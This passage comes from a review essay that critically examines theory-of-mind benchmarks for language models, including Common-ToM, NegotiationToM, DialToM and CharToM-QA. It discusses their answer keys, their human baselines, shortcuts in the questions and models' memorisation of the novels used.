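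The improvement may have a simpler explanation. In the answer key, both callers have accepted the proposition or both have rejected it for 82% of the questions, so the correct answer is the same for A and B at every order. A model that learns this can decide once what the callers think and repeat that answer, without representing what either thinks about the other. Whose belief a question is about matters only for the remaining 18%, about 1,300 questions, and a separate score for them would be more informative.

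This could also explain why GPT-4 did almost as well on third-order questions as on first-order ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports a much steeper decline on story questions selected so that lower-order reasoning should not be enough to answer them. Four leading models averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth, and even GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People, who could not reread the stories, scored only about 9% on fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, so a model's failure at that depth does not show that it lacks an ability people have.

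### Annotators as overhearers

Trained undergraduates annotated the calls. Markowska and colleagues call an annotator an "overhearer", and overhearing is a disadvantage. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites evidence that people in a conversation understand it differently from those who only listen. Participants can check what the other person means, while someone who listens secretly or later has to guess.

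Shared history makes this harder. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) explains that when partners in a matching task describe the same objects to each other over several rounds, they need fewer words and turns as they build up common ground. Close friends and relatives may have been building common ground for years before the recording starts.

The annotators nevertheless agreed fairly well. When four of them labelled the same propositions, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and overall agreement was 0.70. When they extracted their own propositions instead, they often differed, so another team could have ended up with a somewhat different set of questions.

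The hardest distinction seems to be whether something was new to the common ground (JA) or already in it (IN). Markowska and colleagues examined 29 errors by a model they had trained to predict common ground, and 27 were confusions between these two labels. Common-ToM's rules treat the labels alike, so many doubtful judgments don't affect the answer key, but the questions also don't test whether a model can tell what the friends already knew.

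Telephone calls are well suited to being followed by an overhearer, because the callers can't see each other and have to put most things into words. However, the models received only transcripts, which leave out intonation. Markowska and colleagues point out that intonation in English is related to what speakers think their listeners already know.

Markowska and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not reflect what happens in people's minds, and they advise against using it for important decisions about what people believe. A high score on Common-ToM would show that a model interprets a call much as trained outsiders do, but not that the callers would agree with the interpretation, since nobody asked them.

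### Checking overhearers against video

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used video to check what overhearers inferred from dialogues between a searcher and a director. The director's map contains deliberate mistakes, so the two sometimes have different beliefs about where things are.

Three models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, read the transcripts. For every utterance, they recorded changes in what each speaker believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals and commitments, and any belief they shared. Two people did the same from the dialogue alone. A language model then compared these records with the one that annotators had made using video. The table shows the total number of mismatches across the six dialogues.

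| Mismatch with the video-based record | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Leaves something out | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Adds something it neither confirms nor denies | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Other false belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

People had more mismatches than two of the three models, but the comparison is unfair to people. Each model judged its own records, and Claude also judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand and found that 88% of the mismatches o3-mini reported in its own records were correct, compared with 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude. Only 52% of the mismatches Claude reported in the people's records were correct. If these rates held for all six dialogues, people would have about 830 genuine mismatches, fewer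 than any of the models. This rough estimate ignores any mismatches the judges missed.

The clearest difference is that people added far fewer unsupported beliefs. In one case, the searcher says only "yes", and Gemma adds a belief about whether the searcher knows where a platform and a cubicle are. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models make plausible inferences from language without grounding them in the situation. This example fits their conclusion, but some mismatches were unavoidable because nobody had mentioned what the video showed.

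The paper is also unclear about who made the human records. One passage describes two separate pairs of annotators, while another describes the same pair working first without video and then with it. If the same two people did both, their habits of interpretation would appear in both records, and the annotations made without video would look more accurate than they were.

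## DialToM and NegotiationToM: counselling, persuasion and bargaining

Researchers who stage a conversation can assign each participant goals beforehand. The answers to questions about those goals then don't have to depend on an annotator's reading of the dialogue, as the answers in Common-ToM do.

### Bargaining over firewood

For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected 1,030 negotiations of this kind. Pairs of online workers played neighbours at a campsite who had to divide nine packages, three each of food, water and firewood. The researchers randomly ranked the three items for each person, made each package worth 5, 4 or 3 points according to its rank, and paid a small bonus for every point. Before negotiating, participants made up reasons for their assigned ranking. Each pair then chatted until they made a deal or walked away.

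In one of these negotiations, a camper's priorities were food, then firewood, then water. The camper wrote in their notes that the group doesn't drink water often. Yet the camper began by asking for firewood and later told the other side that water was "a little important to us too". From the dialogue alone, an annotator might rank firewood first and overrate water. The recorded priorities suggest that the remark about water was a bargaining move. The camper got all the firewood and two packages of food, scoring 22 points to the other side's 19.

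Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, turned 395 of these dialogues into about 13,800 questions of three types:

- Desires: what are each camper's first, second and third priorities?
- Beliefs: what does each camper think the other's priorities are?
- Intentions: what is a camper trying to do with a particular message, such as build rapport or find out what the other person wants?

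Chan and colleagues had five graduate students record the priorities that each camper seemed to have after each round of messages, or "not given" if the dialogue didn't reveal them. These labels became the answer key for desires, even though the researchers had the campers' assigned priorities. This keeps the questions answerable, since nobody could know a camper's priorities from a greeting, but it also means that models are scored on whether they match the students' reading of the dialogue rather than the assigned priorities.

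In Chan and colleagues' example, a camper says "I really need food too" and asks for all the firewood, two packages of food and one of water. The answer key ranks food as the camper's top priority. In the next round the camper settles for one package of food instead of two, and the key now ranks firewood first. The experiment fixed the camper's priorities before the conversation began, so the two labels can't both match them, and the camper may simply have been making a concession.

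The belief labels come from the same reading of the dialogue. In the example, what each camper believes about the other's priorities always matches the other's desire label. A model could answer the belief questions by working out what the other person seems to want. Humans also scored 91.1% on both the belief and desire questions, which suggests that the two types overlap heavily.

Chan and colleagues adapted their intention labels from CaSiNo, in which three experts had marked the persuasion strategy in each message. "Elicit preference", for example, became an intention to discover the other camper's preferences. The experts' agreement was 0.89 for describing other people's needs but only 0.42 for empathy and for coordination. Chawla and colleagues left those two out of their analysis for this reason, but NegotiationToM includes them.

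Some labels also look wrong. In the same example, the camper argues that the other person is close to the forest and won't need firewood. CaSiNo's guidelines describe this kind of remark as undermining the other person's needs, but the answer key lists no intention for the message.

### The 2024 scores

| | Desires | Beliefs | Intentions (F1) | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.1% | 91.1% | 83.8 | 43.8% |
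| GPT-4, step by step | 63.3% | 58.2% | 34.9 | 2.8% |
| Claude 2.1, step by step | 50.1% | 40.5% | 39.9 | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 30.3% | 24.2% | 30.6 | 1.1% |

An answer about desires or beliefs counted as correct only if all three priorities were right. The human scores come from a majority vote among three graduate students, and such a vote is usually more accurate than one person's answers. Even so, the vote matched the answer key on all three mental states less than half the time, probably because a message can have several intentions.

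GPT-4's score depended heavily on the format. It got 62.8% on desires when one prompt contained all three questions, 40.0% when Chan and colleagues asked them separately, and 20.1% when they asked for a ranking. In some cases GPT-4 identified water as first and food as last but failed to place firewood second. Failing to place the one remaining item is an error of elimination, so it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the camper.

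Chan and colleagues also checked for contamination by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to continue 100 CaSiNo dialogues word for word. Neither model reproduced any of them, which makes verbatim memorisation unlikely, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out contamination.

### Scoring models against the assigned priorities

Other researchers have used CaSiNo's assigned priorities as the answer key. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (2022) set the task of predicting the other side's priorities from a partial negotiation. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, instead asked for a probability for each of the six possible orderings of those priorities.

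Their system starts with a probability of one sixth for each order. As the dialogue proceeds, a language model with 8 billion parameters rates how well it fits each order, and the system multiplies the old probabilities by these ratings and rescales them to add up to 1. Cui and Lin then trained a second model of the same size to write out such probabilities itself. They scored the results with the Brier score:

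*B = (1/6) Σ (p − y)²*

Here *p* is the probability given to an order, and *y* is 1 for the true order and 0 for the other five. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gives all six orders equal probability scores 5/36, or about 0.139. This scoring is fairer than requiring an exact answer early on, because a model can spread its probability across several orders when the campers have barely spoken.

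Over 1,054 turns from 150 dialogues, the original system scored 0.085 and the second model 0.114. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.194, worse than treating all orders as equally likely. Its problem was probably overconfidence more than ignorance about the camper. Cui and Lin took its probabilities from only five sampled answers, so these often could not reflect much uncertainty. A model that was always completely certain would also score 0.194 if it were right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

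Assigned priorities are a good answer key only for questions about what each camper wanted, because the researchers told the campers what to want and the bonus gave them a reason to want it. The priorities don't show what either camper thought the other wanted, and nobody recorded it.

### MindCraft: asking the players

*MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) had already recorded this kind of belief by interrupting people to ask about it during 100 sessions of a building game in Minecraft. In each session, two players had to make a particular material together, but each had only part of the recipe, and in most sessions they also had different tools. They could communicate only by typing.

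Every 75 seconds the game paused and each player answered three questions, each paired with a question for the other player. One player might have to say whether they had made blue wool, while the other had to say whether their partner had. The first player's answer was used to check the second's, and a mismatch could reveal a false belief that no outside annotator would have noticed.

The players were often wrong about each other. At the start of a game, their answers about what one of them was currently making matched only about 12% of the time, rising to over 60% by the end. NegotiationToM was labelled on the assumption that campers correctly understand what they have heard, so its labels may miss many real misunderstandings. A drawback of the method is that asking players every 75 seconds what their partner is doing will probably make them watch their partner more closely.

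### Literal and functional theory of mind

Knowing what someone will do is useful only if it affects one's own choices. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to another agent by responding rationally to what it does. Literal theory of mind includes predicting beliefs, desires and emotions, which they treat as more abstract descriptions of behaviour.

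Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks for language models test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Such tests are often enough for psychologists, who expect a person who predicts correctly to use the prediction. But they say nobody can assume this of a language model, because its answer to one question may have no connection to its next decision.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The third column shows how many points a model lost per round compared with perfect play, and the last shows how many it would have lost by acting on its own predictions.

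| Player | Opponent's move predicted | Points lost | Points lost if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted rock but still played about as well as someone choosing at random. The small reasoning model in the last row played almost perfectly despite making poor predictions, so neither ability guarantees the other. However, it lost 0.91 points per round when the opponent's moves varied in response to its own.

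These results support the distinction more strongly than they support any conclusion about current models, because Riemer and colleagues tested open models that were already modest by 2025 standards. They also accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who will make the decision. A benchmark that tests only prediction is therefore incomplete, but calling it "broken", as their title does, seems too strong.

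Cui and Lin looked for the same gap in bargaining. They worked out which action best fitted the trained model's beliefs, using a formula that adds up both campers' expected points. The model chose that action in 49 of the 116 decisions where its top guess about the other camper's priorities was right, and in 27 of the 65 where the guess was wrong, which is almost the same rate. Some mismatches may have been sensible, because the formula weights both campers' points equally, whereas CaSiNo paid people only for their own.

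### DialToM's two tasks

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to three existing collections of human dialogue. The first has 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons for change. The second has 1,300 conversations between people seeking emotional support and people offering it. The third has 1,017 conversations in which one participant tries to persuade another to donate part of their payment to Save the Children. The paper describes all this material as naturalistic and high-stakes. That description fits the counselling better than the persuasion, where researchers assigned the roles and the sum under discussion in one example is $2.

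Yadav and colleagues cut the conversations into 5,943 passages of about 200 words. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote a profile of the client, support seeker or person being persuaded. The profile describes six mental states: a belief, a desire, an intention, an emotion, something the person knows, and how much they trust the other speaker. Trust is a sensible addition to the usual list because in these conversations one person is trying to influence another.

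In the inference task, a model reads the passage and chooses the correct description of a mental state from four options, all written by GPT-4o. In one passage, a client says that drinking will have little place in their life because they want to go to law school. The option marked correct says that the client feels determined to drink less because of their long-term goals.

In the forecasting task, the model sees the profile without any dialogue and has to choose the real continuation from four options, three of which GPT-4o wrote. In one item, the client believes that drinking is risky but hard to avoid socially, wants to fit in with friends, and does not want to disappoint the family. In the real continuation, the counsellor asks whether being with friends is easier with alcohol, and the client replies that it's "just there". In one of GPT-4o's versions, the counsellor asks about peer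 pressure, and the client says it would be easier to refuse if more friends felt the same way.

Yadav and colleagues call the first task literal and the second functional. Both are literal under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, because the model only predicts what other people will say and never has to respond to them. The forecasting task is closer to SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do with the mouldy chips, except that DialToM gives the model the mental states and no story.

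### Why remove the dialogue?

DialToM's most unusual choice is to remove the dialogue. Yadav and colleagues argue that a model shown the conversation may pick the continuation that stays on topic or repeats words from the previous message, without considering anyone's mental state. With only a profile, it has to connect the states to behaviour. They compare this to the theory of planned behaviour in psychology, which predicts people's actions from factors such as their attitude to an action and how much control they think they have over it.

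Removing the dialogue makes sense because it blocks the topical shortcut, but a profile may not contain enough information to identify what happened next. The theory of planned behaviour might predict whether someone will donate, but it wouldn't predict their next sentence. The counsellor also speaks in each continuation, often first, and the profile contains nothing about the counsellor's thoughts.

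A profile can give little basis for choosing the real continuation, as one persuasion item shows. Its profile describes a person who thinks Save the Children is a good cause, intends to donate $1 and trusts the persuader. All four continuations show two people speaking warmly about charity. In the real one, evidently, the person remembers a church group collecting coins, because they had just mentioned knowing of the charity since childhood. The profile doesn't include that memory or anything else that clearly favours this continuation.

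### Strong inference, poor forecasting

Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows results for some of them, averaged over the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score 25% on both tasks.

| Model | Inference | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.8% | 10.8% |
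| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 9.9% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 68.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 11.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models averaged over 80% on inference, but 12 scored below 25% on forecasting. Trust was often the hardest state to infer. GPT-4.1 scored 78% on trust and at least 96% on every other state. However, GPT-4o's statements about trust are inconsistent. Some give a plain yes and others give a degree, such as "moderately trustworthy", so a few options may be hard to tell apart.

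These scores come from far fewer items than the 5,943 passages might suggest. Paid checkers reviewed 1,000 forecasting items, and Yadav and colleagues discarded the 477 on which the pooled judgments did not support the answer key. (They report keeping 54.3%, the average of the rates for the three kinds of conversation.) Only 136 of the 400 items for counselling were kept, compared with 999 of 1,200 inference items. Yadav and colleagues see the heavy losses as a sign of strict quality control, but they also suggest that many profiles don't point to a single continuation.

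### Do models prefer model-written dialogue?

A model that could not interpret the profiles at all would guess correctly about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the real continuation in only 8 of the 136 counselling items, so something about the other options must have led it to choose them. Llama 3.1 8B is even stronger evidence of this, because it did little better than chance on inference but far worse than chance on forecasting. Weak reasoning about mental states would not by itself produce such consistent errors.

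Who wrote the options could explain this. Real speakers hesitate, repeat words and leave sentences unfinished. GPT-4o's speakers talk in complete sentences and state their feelings clearly, because GPT-4o wrote their lines to express a particular mental state. Models may judge that kind of dialogue more plausible, or match it more easily to a profile that GPT-4o also wrote.

None of DialToM's experiments isolates the effect of authorship, but several bear on it:

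- **Unrelated distractors.** When Yadav and colleagues replaced the distractors with passages from other conversations, scores rose by 44 to 83 points, and GPT-5 reached 95% on counselling. But this changed the topic of the wrong options, so models could eliminate them without considering style or mental states.
- **The full dialogue.** On 100 items, restoring the earlier conversation raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 28% to 65%. GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B only 16%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two lack functional theory of mind. But with the conversation in view, they should have been able to beat chance by following the topic, so a pull towards the distractors seems at least as likely.
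- **"None of the above."** Given a profile that contradicted every continuation, Mistral 24B chose this option at least 97% of the time. With the original profiles, it almost never did. It was evidently reading the profiles and finding GPT-4o's continuations compatible with them.

The checkers' agreement scores were between 0.24 and 0.37 for the real continuations and between 0.57 and 0.92 for the distractors. People also had trouble recognising the real continuation as the right answer, so a preference for model-written prose can't be the whole explanation. The real continuations may be less closely connected to the profiles.

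A direct test would be to have GPT-4o rewrite each real continuation in the style of its distractors while keeping the content. If scores rose sharply, the original results would have reflected style more than theory of mind.

### What Gemini 3 Pro may have noticed

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 83% is also hard to interpret, because the model could have reasoned from the profiles or worked out which option was real human speech. Its published reasoning contains signs of both. On one item, it checks a client's intention to make a list about asthma against each continuation, and it also treats the words "Um, okay" as evidence for the right one because they fit the client's uncertainty. On another, it chooses an answer by considering how researchers usually build such datasets.

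When the profile contradicted all the continuations, Gemini 3 Pro chose "none of the above" on 80% to 95% of items, so it was not ignoring the profile and picking the human text every time. It could still have chosen by style when several continuations fitted the profile.

Yadav and colleagues next tested whether Gemini's reasoning would help weaker models. They removed the final sentences of the reasoning, hid references to the answer options, and gave the rest to two Mistral models along with the counselling items. They did the same with GPT-5's reasoning.

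| Model | On its own | With Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning | With GPT-5's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.9% | 60% | 7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 6.6% | 49% | 12% |

DialToM concludes that Gemini has an explicit method that other models can follow. The gains are large, but Gemini's reasoning also reveals answers. In the asthma example, it quotes the client's words from the correct continuation and calls them "the key", so a weak model could find the answer by matching those words. GPT-5's reasoning is a poor comparison because GPT-5 got only 15% of the counselling items right, so its reasoning would usually have pointed to a wrong option.

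There is some independent evidence that the two models reasoned differently. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 gave Gemini 6.0 points out of 8 and GPT-5 3.9, mainly because Gemini more often checked its choice against the rest of the profile. This suggests that Gemini used the mental states, though it doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model. Yadav and colleagues used its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only in a further check of the "none of the above" option.

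### Two unreliable human baselines

Yadav and colleagues say that experts find the forecasting items unambiguous, based on a sample of 20 counselling items. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, while one of the paper's authors, who has experience of assessing such dialogues, got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. A perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%, which is also Gemini 3 Pro's score on the full set of counselling items, so the counsellor's result doesn't establish that experts are better than Gemini. The other expert's four errors count against the claim that the items are unambiguous.

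The human baseline for the inference task is harder to explain. Three crowdworkers averaged 32% on counselling and 24% on each of the other two sets, which is close to guessing, while most models scored over 80%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low human scores to specialised dialogues, lapses of attention and well-designed distractors. But they also say that workers had to score at least 80% on a version of the same task to be recruited, and the people who checked the answers agreed strongly about which were right.

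When workers got an item wrong, they also nearly always chose the same wrong option as each other. Tired people would disagree more, but a mismatch between the order of the options on the workers' screens and the order in the answer key would produce both near-perfect agreement and a score around 25%. Yadav and colleagues tested whether workers favoured certain screen positions, but they don't report checking for such a mismatch. Until somebody does, these scores are weak evidence that models infer mental states from dialogue better than ordinary people.

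## CharToM-QA: the minds of characters in novels

People often understand someone because they have known them for years. A stranger who hears a man say "I'm fine" can judge only by his words and tone, while his sister may remember that he said the same thing the week he lost his job. DialToM's profiles leave out most of this kind of history, and the characters in ToMi and BigToM have none.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, argue that such knowledge is central to how people understand other minds. They built CharToM-QA from novels, which describe their characters' pasts at length and are available for anyone to read. They write the task as *P(a | q, W, G)*, the probability of an answer *a* given a question *q*, a passage *W* and the whole book *G*. Most earlier benchmarks have no *G* because their characters exist only in the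 passage.

One item uses a passage from *The Count of Monte Cristo* in which the prosecutor Villefort goes home and sleeps well, although his inquiries have taught him little. The question is what the Count believes about Villefort's attitude to him and what he expects Villefort to do. According to the answer key, the Count knows that Villefort suspects him and will look everywhere for information. A reader of the novel has good reason to agree, because Villefort has just questioned two men about the Count, both of whom were the Count in disguise.

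### From readers' notes to 1,035 questions

The answer key starts with ordinary readers. On reading apps such as Kindle, people can underline a passage and attach a public note about it. Zhou and colleagues took novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, used licensed Chinese translations of them, and kept the 20 books with the most notes. They then turned the notes into questions:

1. A language model picked out notes that describe a character's belief, intention, emotion or desire.
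2. Annotators with a background in literature extracted the few words that describe the mental state, without adding any inference of their own.
3. GPT-4o rewrote those words as a full sentence, which became the correct answer once an annotator had checked it.
4. GPT-4o wrote questions that the sentence would answer, then screened them without seeing the passage. When it could see the passage, it approved weak questions by linking them to trivial details.
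5. Annotators chose the best of up to four questions, and GPT-4o wrote three distractors.

CharToM-QA contains 1,035 questions about 150 characters. Emotions account for 45% of the questions and beliefs for 19%, so the benchmark avoids the usual concentration on belief. Four novels (*Madame Bovary*, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Crime and Punishment* and *Of Human Bondage*) supply 43% of the questions.

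GPT-4o worded both the correct answers and the distractors, so a model can't find the right option by looking for human prose, as it might in DialToM. But GPT-4o could also base the distractors on mistakes that models had made when answering in their own words. This makes the multiple-choice questions harder for those models in particular and may make them look worse compared with people.

Zhou and colleagues had two annotators who knew the books check 100 of the notes, from four novels. The annotators judged 80 accurate, 13 open to interpretation but compatible with the book, and 7 wrong. Zhou and colleagues count the first two groups as accurate, for a total of 93%. That seems too generous for a multiple-choice test, because a question based on a debatable interpretation may have a second defensible answer, even if the interpretation makes a good note.

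### Scoring answers in a model's own words

CharToM-QA also has a version without answer options. GPT-4o divides each correct answer into "bonus points", about 1.5 per question on average, and checks which of them a model's answer covers. It also penalises any answer in which it finds a factual or logical error. Answers must be roughly as long as the correct one, since a model could otherwise collect points by writing more.

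With the longest English passages, GPT-4o covered 35% to 53% of the points, depending on the kind of mental state, and 48% to 61% of its answers contained an error. Human experts also graded a sample of answers, and their grades correlated more strongly with the share of points covered (0.92) than with two standard measures of text similarity (0.81 and 0.72). The scoring therefore seems to reflect how well an answer matches the key, but it can't correct errors in the key.

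An item from Balzac's *Father Goriot* probably has such a fault. At dinner, Vautrin fills the glasses of his neighbours, Eugène and Goriot. He pours himself only a few drops, then complains that the wine is corked. The question is why he served the other two first. According to the key, he is flattering them so that his "business" does not fall through. GPT-4o answered that he wanted to seem friendly and put Eugène at ease while hiding his real intentions. It got one of the two points, and a penalty because nothing in the passage suggests that Vautrin was trying to overcome Eugène's coldness.

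In the novel, Vautrin has drugged the wine to put Eugène to sleep, because Eugène is about to warn a family about a duel that Vautrin has arranged. The key is right that Vautrin is protecting his plan, but flattery has little to do with it. None of the four multiple-choice options mentions the drug either. GPT-4o chose the option that Vautrin was testing his neighbours' reaction to the wine, which might also tempt a reader who remembers the scene.

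### What reading the book was worth

For the human study, Zhou and colleagues recruited eight native Chinese speakers who had doctorates or were studying for them. They answered 150 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese, about five of the novels. Two people answered each question, one who had read the book and one who hadn't. Each participant answered as many questions about books they had read as about books they hadn't, so a difference in general ability can't easily explain the results.

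Participants first answered from a short passage, then saw a longer one, with up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, and could change their answer. Zhou and colleagues classed 104 of the questions as indirect, meaning the passage did not contain the answer even in other words. Guessing would score 25%.

| | All questions, short passage | All questions, longer passage | Indirect questions, short passage | Indirect questions, longer passage |
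|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

With the short passage, people who had read the book scored 18 points higher than people who hadn't. With the longer one, they scored 13 points higher. Zhou and colleagues put the gap at about 21 points, which is true only of the indirect questions. The table also implies that, with the longer passage, people who had read the book answered 30 of the 46 direct questions correctly and the others answered 31. Knowing the book helped only when the answer was missing from the passage, as expected from the argument about personal history. With eight participants, a few people with unusually good or bad memories could have changed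 the size of the gap, but the pattern is hard to explain another way.

The comparison with models is less clear. With the longer passage, people who had read the books beat all three models. With the short passage, these readers got 89 questions right and R1 got 81, a difference well within sampling error. Even comparing each at its better passage length, readers lead R1 by only 93 to 81. At both lengths, R1 did at least as well as people who had not read the book.

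### More text helped people but not these models

The longer passage raised people's scores by three to seven points and lowered the models' scores by five to eight. People may have improved partly because they saw the question twice, while the models saw it only once. The models' decline may be partly chance, since GPT-4o's average on all 1,035 questions barely changed with passage length, going from about 52% to 53% in Chinese and from 54% to 53% in English.

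The extra text did help models make fewer errors. When GPT-4o answered belief questions in its own words in English, the share of its answers with an error fell from 66% to 52%, though the answers covered few additional points.

A passage of 2,000 tokens is also a tiny part of a novel, well under 1% of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, so it may contain nothing about the earlier events that explain a character's behaviour. In *EvolvTrip*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of the earlier plot, which are closer to a personal history. They tested 16 models with and without these summaries on their benchmark, LitCharToM, which has 2,539 questions about 20 classic novels.

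The CharToM-QA paper reports that all the models did worse with the summaries, but its tables contradict this. The seven models with 14 billion parameters or fewer did worse, while the other nine improved. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.2 points, reaching 71.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its output gained almost eight. Larger models can therefore use a character's history when they receive it in compact form. The strongest models may have gained little because they already knew the plots.

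LitCharToM is weaker evidence about what readers understand, because GPT-4o wrote its answer key, partly from the characters' recorded thoughts. GPT-4o also turned the same material into short statements of what each character believes or feels. Adding these statements to the prompt raised R1's score from 70.7% to 74.4%. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the structured format, but some of the statements may have revealed the answer.

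### Books that models already know

CharToM-QA's novels are famous and free to download, so models have almost certainly trained on them. Zhou and colleagues read R1's reasoning on 100 questions and found that in 76 it began by recalling the character's background or earlier events. R1 could therefore draw on other parts of the whole book *G* even when the prompt contained only a short passage *W*. This may explain why a longer passage added so little.

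*Speak, Memory* (2023) tests whether a model knows a particular book with a "name cloze", in which the model fills in the one name missing from a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that mentions nobody else. The wording gives almost no clue to the name, so a model that often succeeds has probably memorised the book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports more extreme memorisation, with thousands of words of the first *Harry Potter* novel extracted almost verbatim from every commercial model tested. The longest single block, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about 9,000 words.

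Chinese translations give limited protection. *OWL* (2025) found high recall for well-known titles such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and almost none for less prominent books or for translations that models had not seen. A model may therefore be unable to reproduce the exact wording of a Chinese *Madame Bovary*, but it can still have learned what Emma Bovary does and why critics think she does it. GPT-4o scored about the same in both languages.

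It is arguably fair for a model to remember the novel itself, because the human readers did too. But the notes were publicly available online, and a model that had seen the note behind a question could recall the answer without thinking about the character. Both kinds of memory would tend to raise the models' scores, so they don't explain why GPT-4o did worse than readers, but they would make a very high score hard to interpret.

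An earlier benchmark based on film scripts, ToM-in-AMC, measured the effect of memory directly. *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built it by hiding the speakers' names in scenes from 1,007 scripts. A model reads scenes from the first three-fifths of a script and must then identify which of up to five main characters is speaking in later scenes. The task comes from *TVShowGuess* (2022), which did the same with television series.

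Two people who had not seen the films identified 88.0% of the speakers in a sample from 11 scripts. They needed earlier scenes to identify the speakers in 93% of the scenes, so the task does depend on getting to know the characters. Yu and colleagues gave characters new names to prevent GPT-4 from relying on memory. It then scored 67.8% after seeing 20 example scenes, and 68.2% when it first wrote descriptions of each character's personality, emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions. With the original names, it scored 69.2% without seeing any earlier scenes, so remembering the films helped it about as much as reading them.

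ToM-in-AMC has a reliable answer key because the script records who speaks each line. But identifying a speaker is only indirect evidence that a model understands them. Most main characters in the scripts are men, so a model can often identify a woman from her gender alone. The location of a scene can also reveal who is in it.

Testing on newer books is another way to limit memorisation. *Think Before you Write* (2026), a paper on written descriptions of characters, includes novels from 2022 and 2023 in its tests. Models trained since then may have seen these novels too, but readers have had less time to publish commentary on them.

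### A newer score, and a test with short stories

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on 201 questions about classic novels, evidently the belief questions from CharToM-QA. GPT-4o had scored 55% on those questions when given the longest passages. The readers scored 62% on a different selection of questions, which covered all four kinds of mental state, so GPT-5.4's score doesn't show that it has overtaken them.

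Yang, Zhao and colleagues criticise CharToM-QA because models have probably seen the novels, and because the passages are so long that a wrong answer could reflect trouble with length more than with mental states. Their own test uses summaries, averaging 93 words, of stories that people had posted online. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops among the trees beside an injured person. Mark can't see this, and the question is whether he will look for Rufus or call an ambulance.

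GPT-5.4 answered 61% of the 500 questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 69%, and two people averaged 92% on 50 questions each. Short passages evidently don't make the task easy for models. GPT-5.4 was also much further above chance on the famous novels than on these obscure stories, as we would expect if remembering the novels had helped it.

However, the two tests also differ in their questions. Those in CharToM-QA name the mental state, whereas a question about what Mark will do next requires the model to realise that his knowledge matters. When Yang, Zhao and colleagues told models to consider what the character knew, accuracy rose by 15 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. As with the mouldy chips in SimpleToM, part of the difficulty was recognising that the character's knowledge was relevant.

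### Readers' interpretations as an answer key

Even people who had read the book and saw the longer passage disagreed with CharToM-QA's answer key on 38% of questions. They may have forgotten the story, preferred another reasonable interpretation, or been right when the key was wrong. Only one such reader answered each question, so the study can't separate these explanations. As a rough estimate from the audit of the notes, if readers had missed every question based on a disputed or mistaken note, those questions would account for about 20 of the 38 points. The remaining errors would have to come from readers' memories or from faults introduced later, such as when GPT-4o wrote the distractors.

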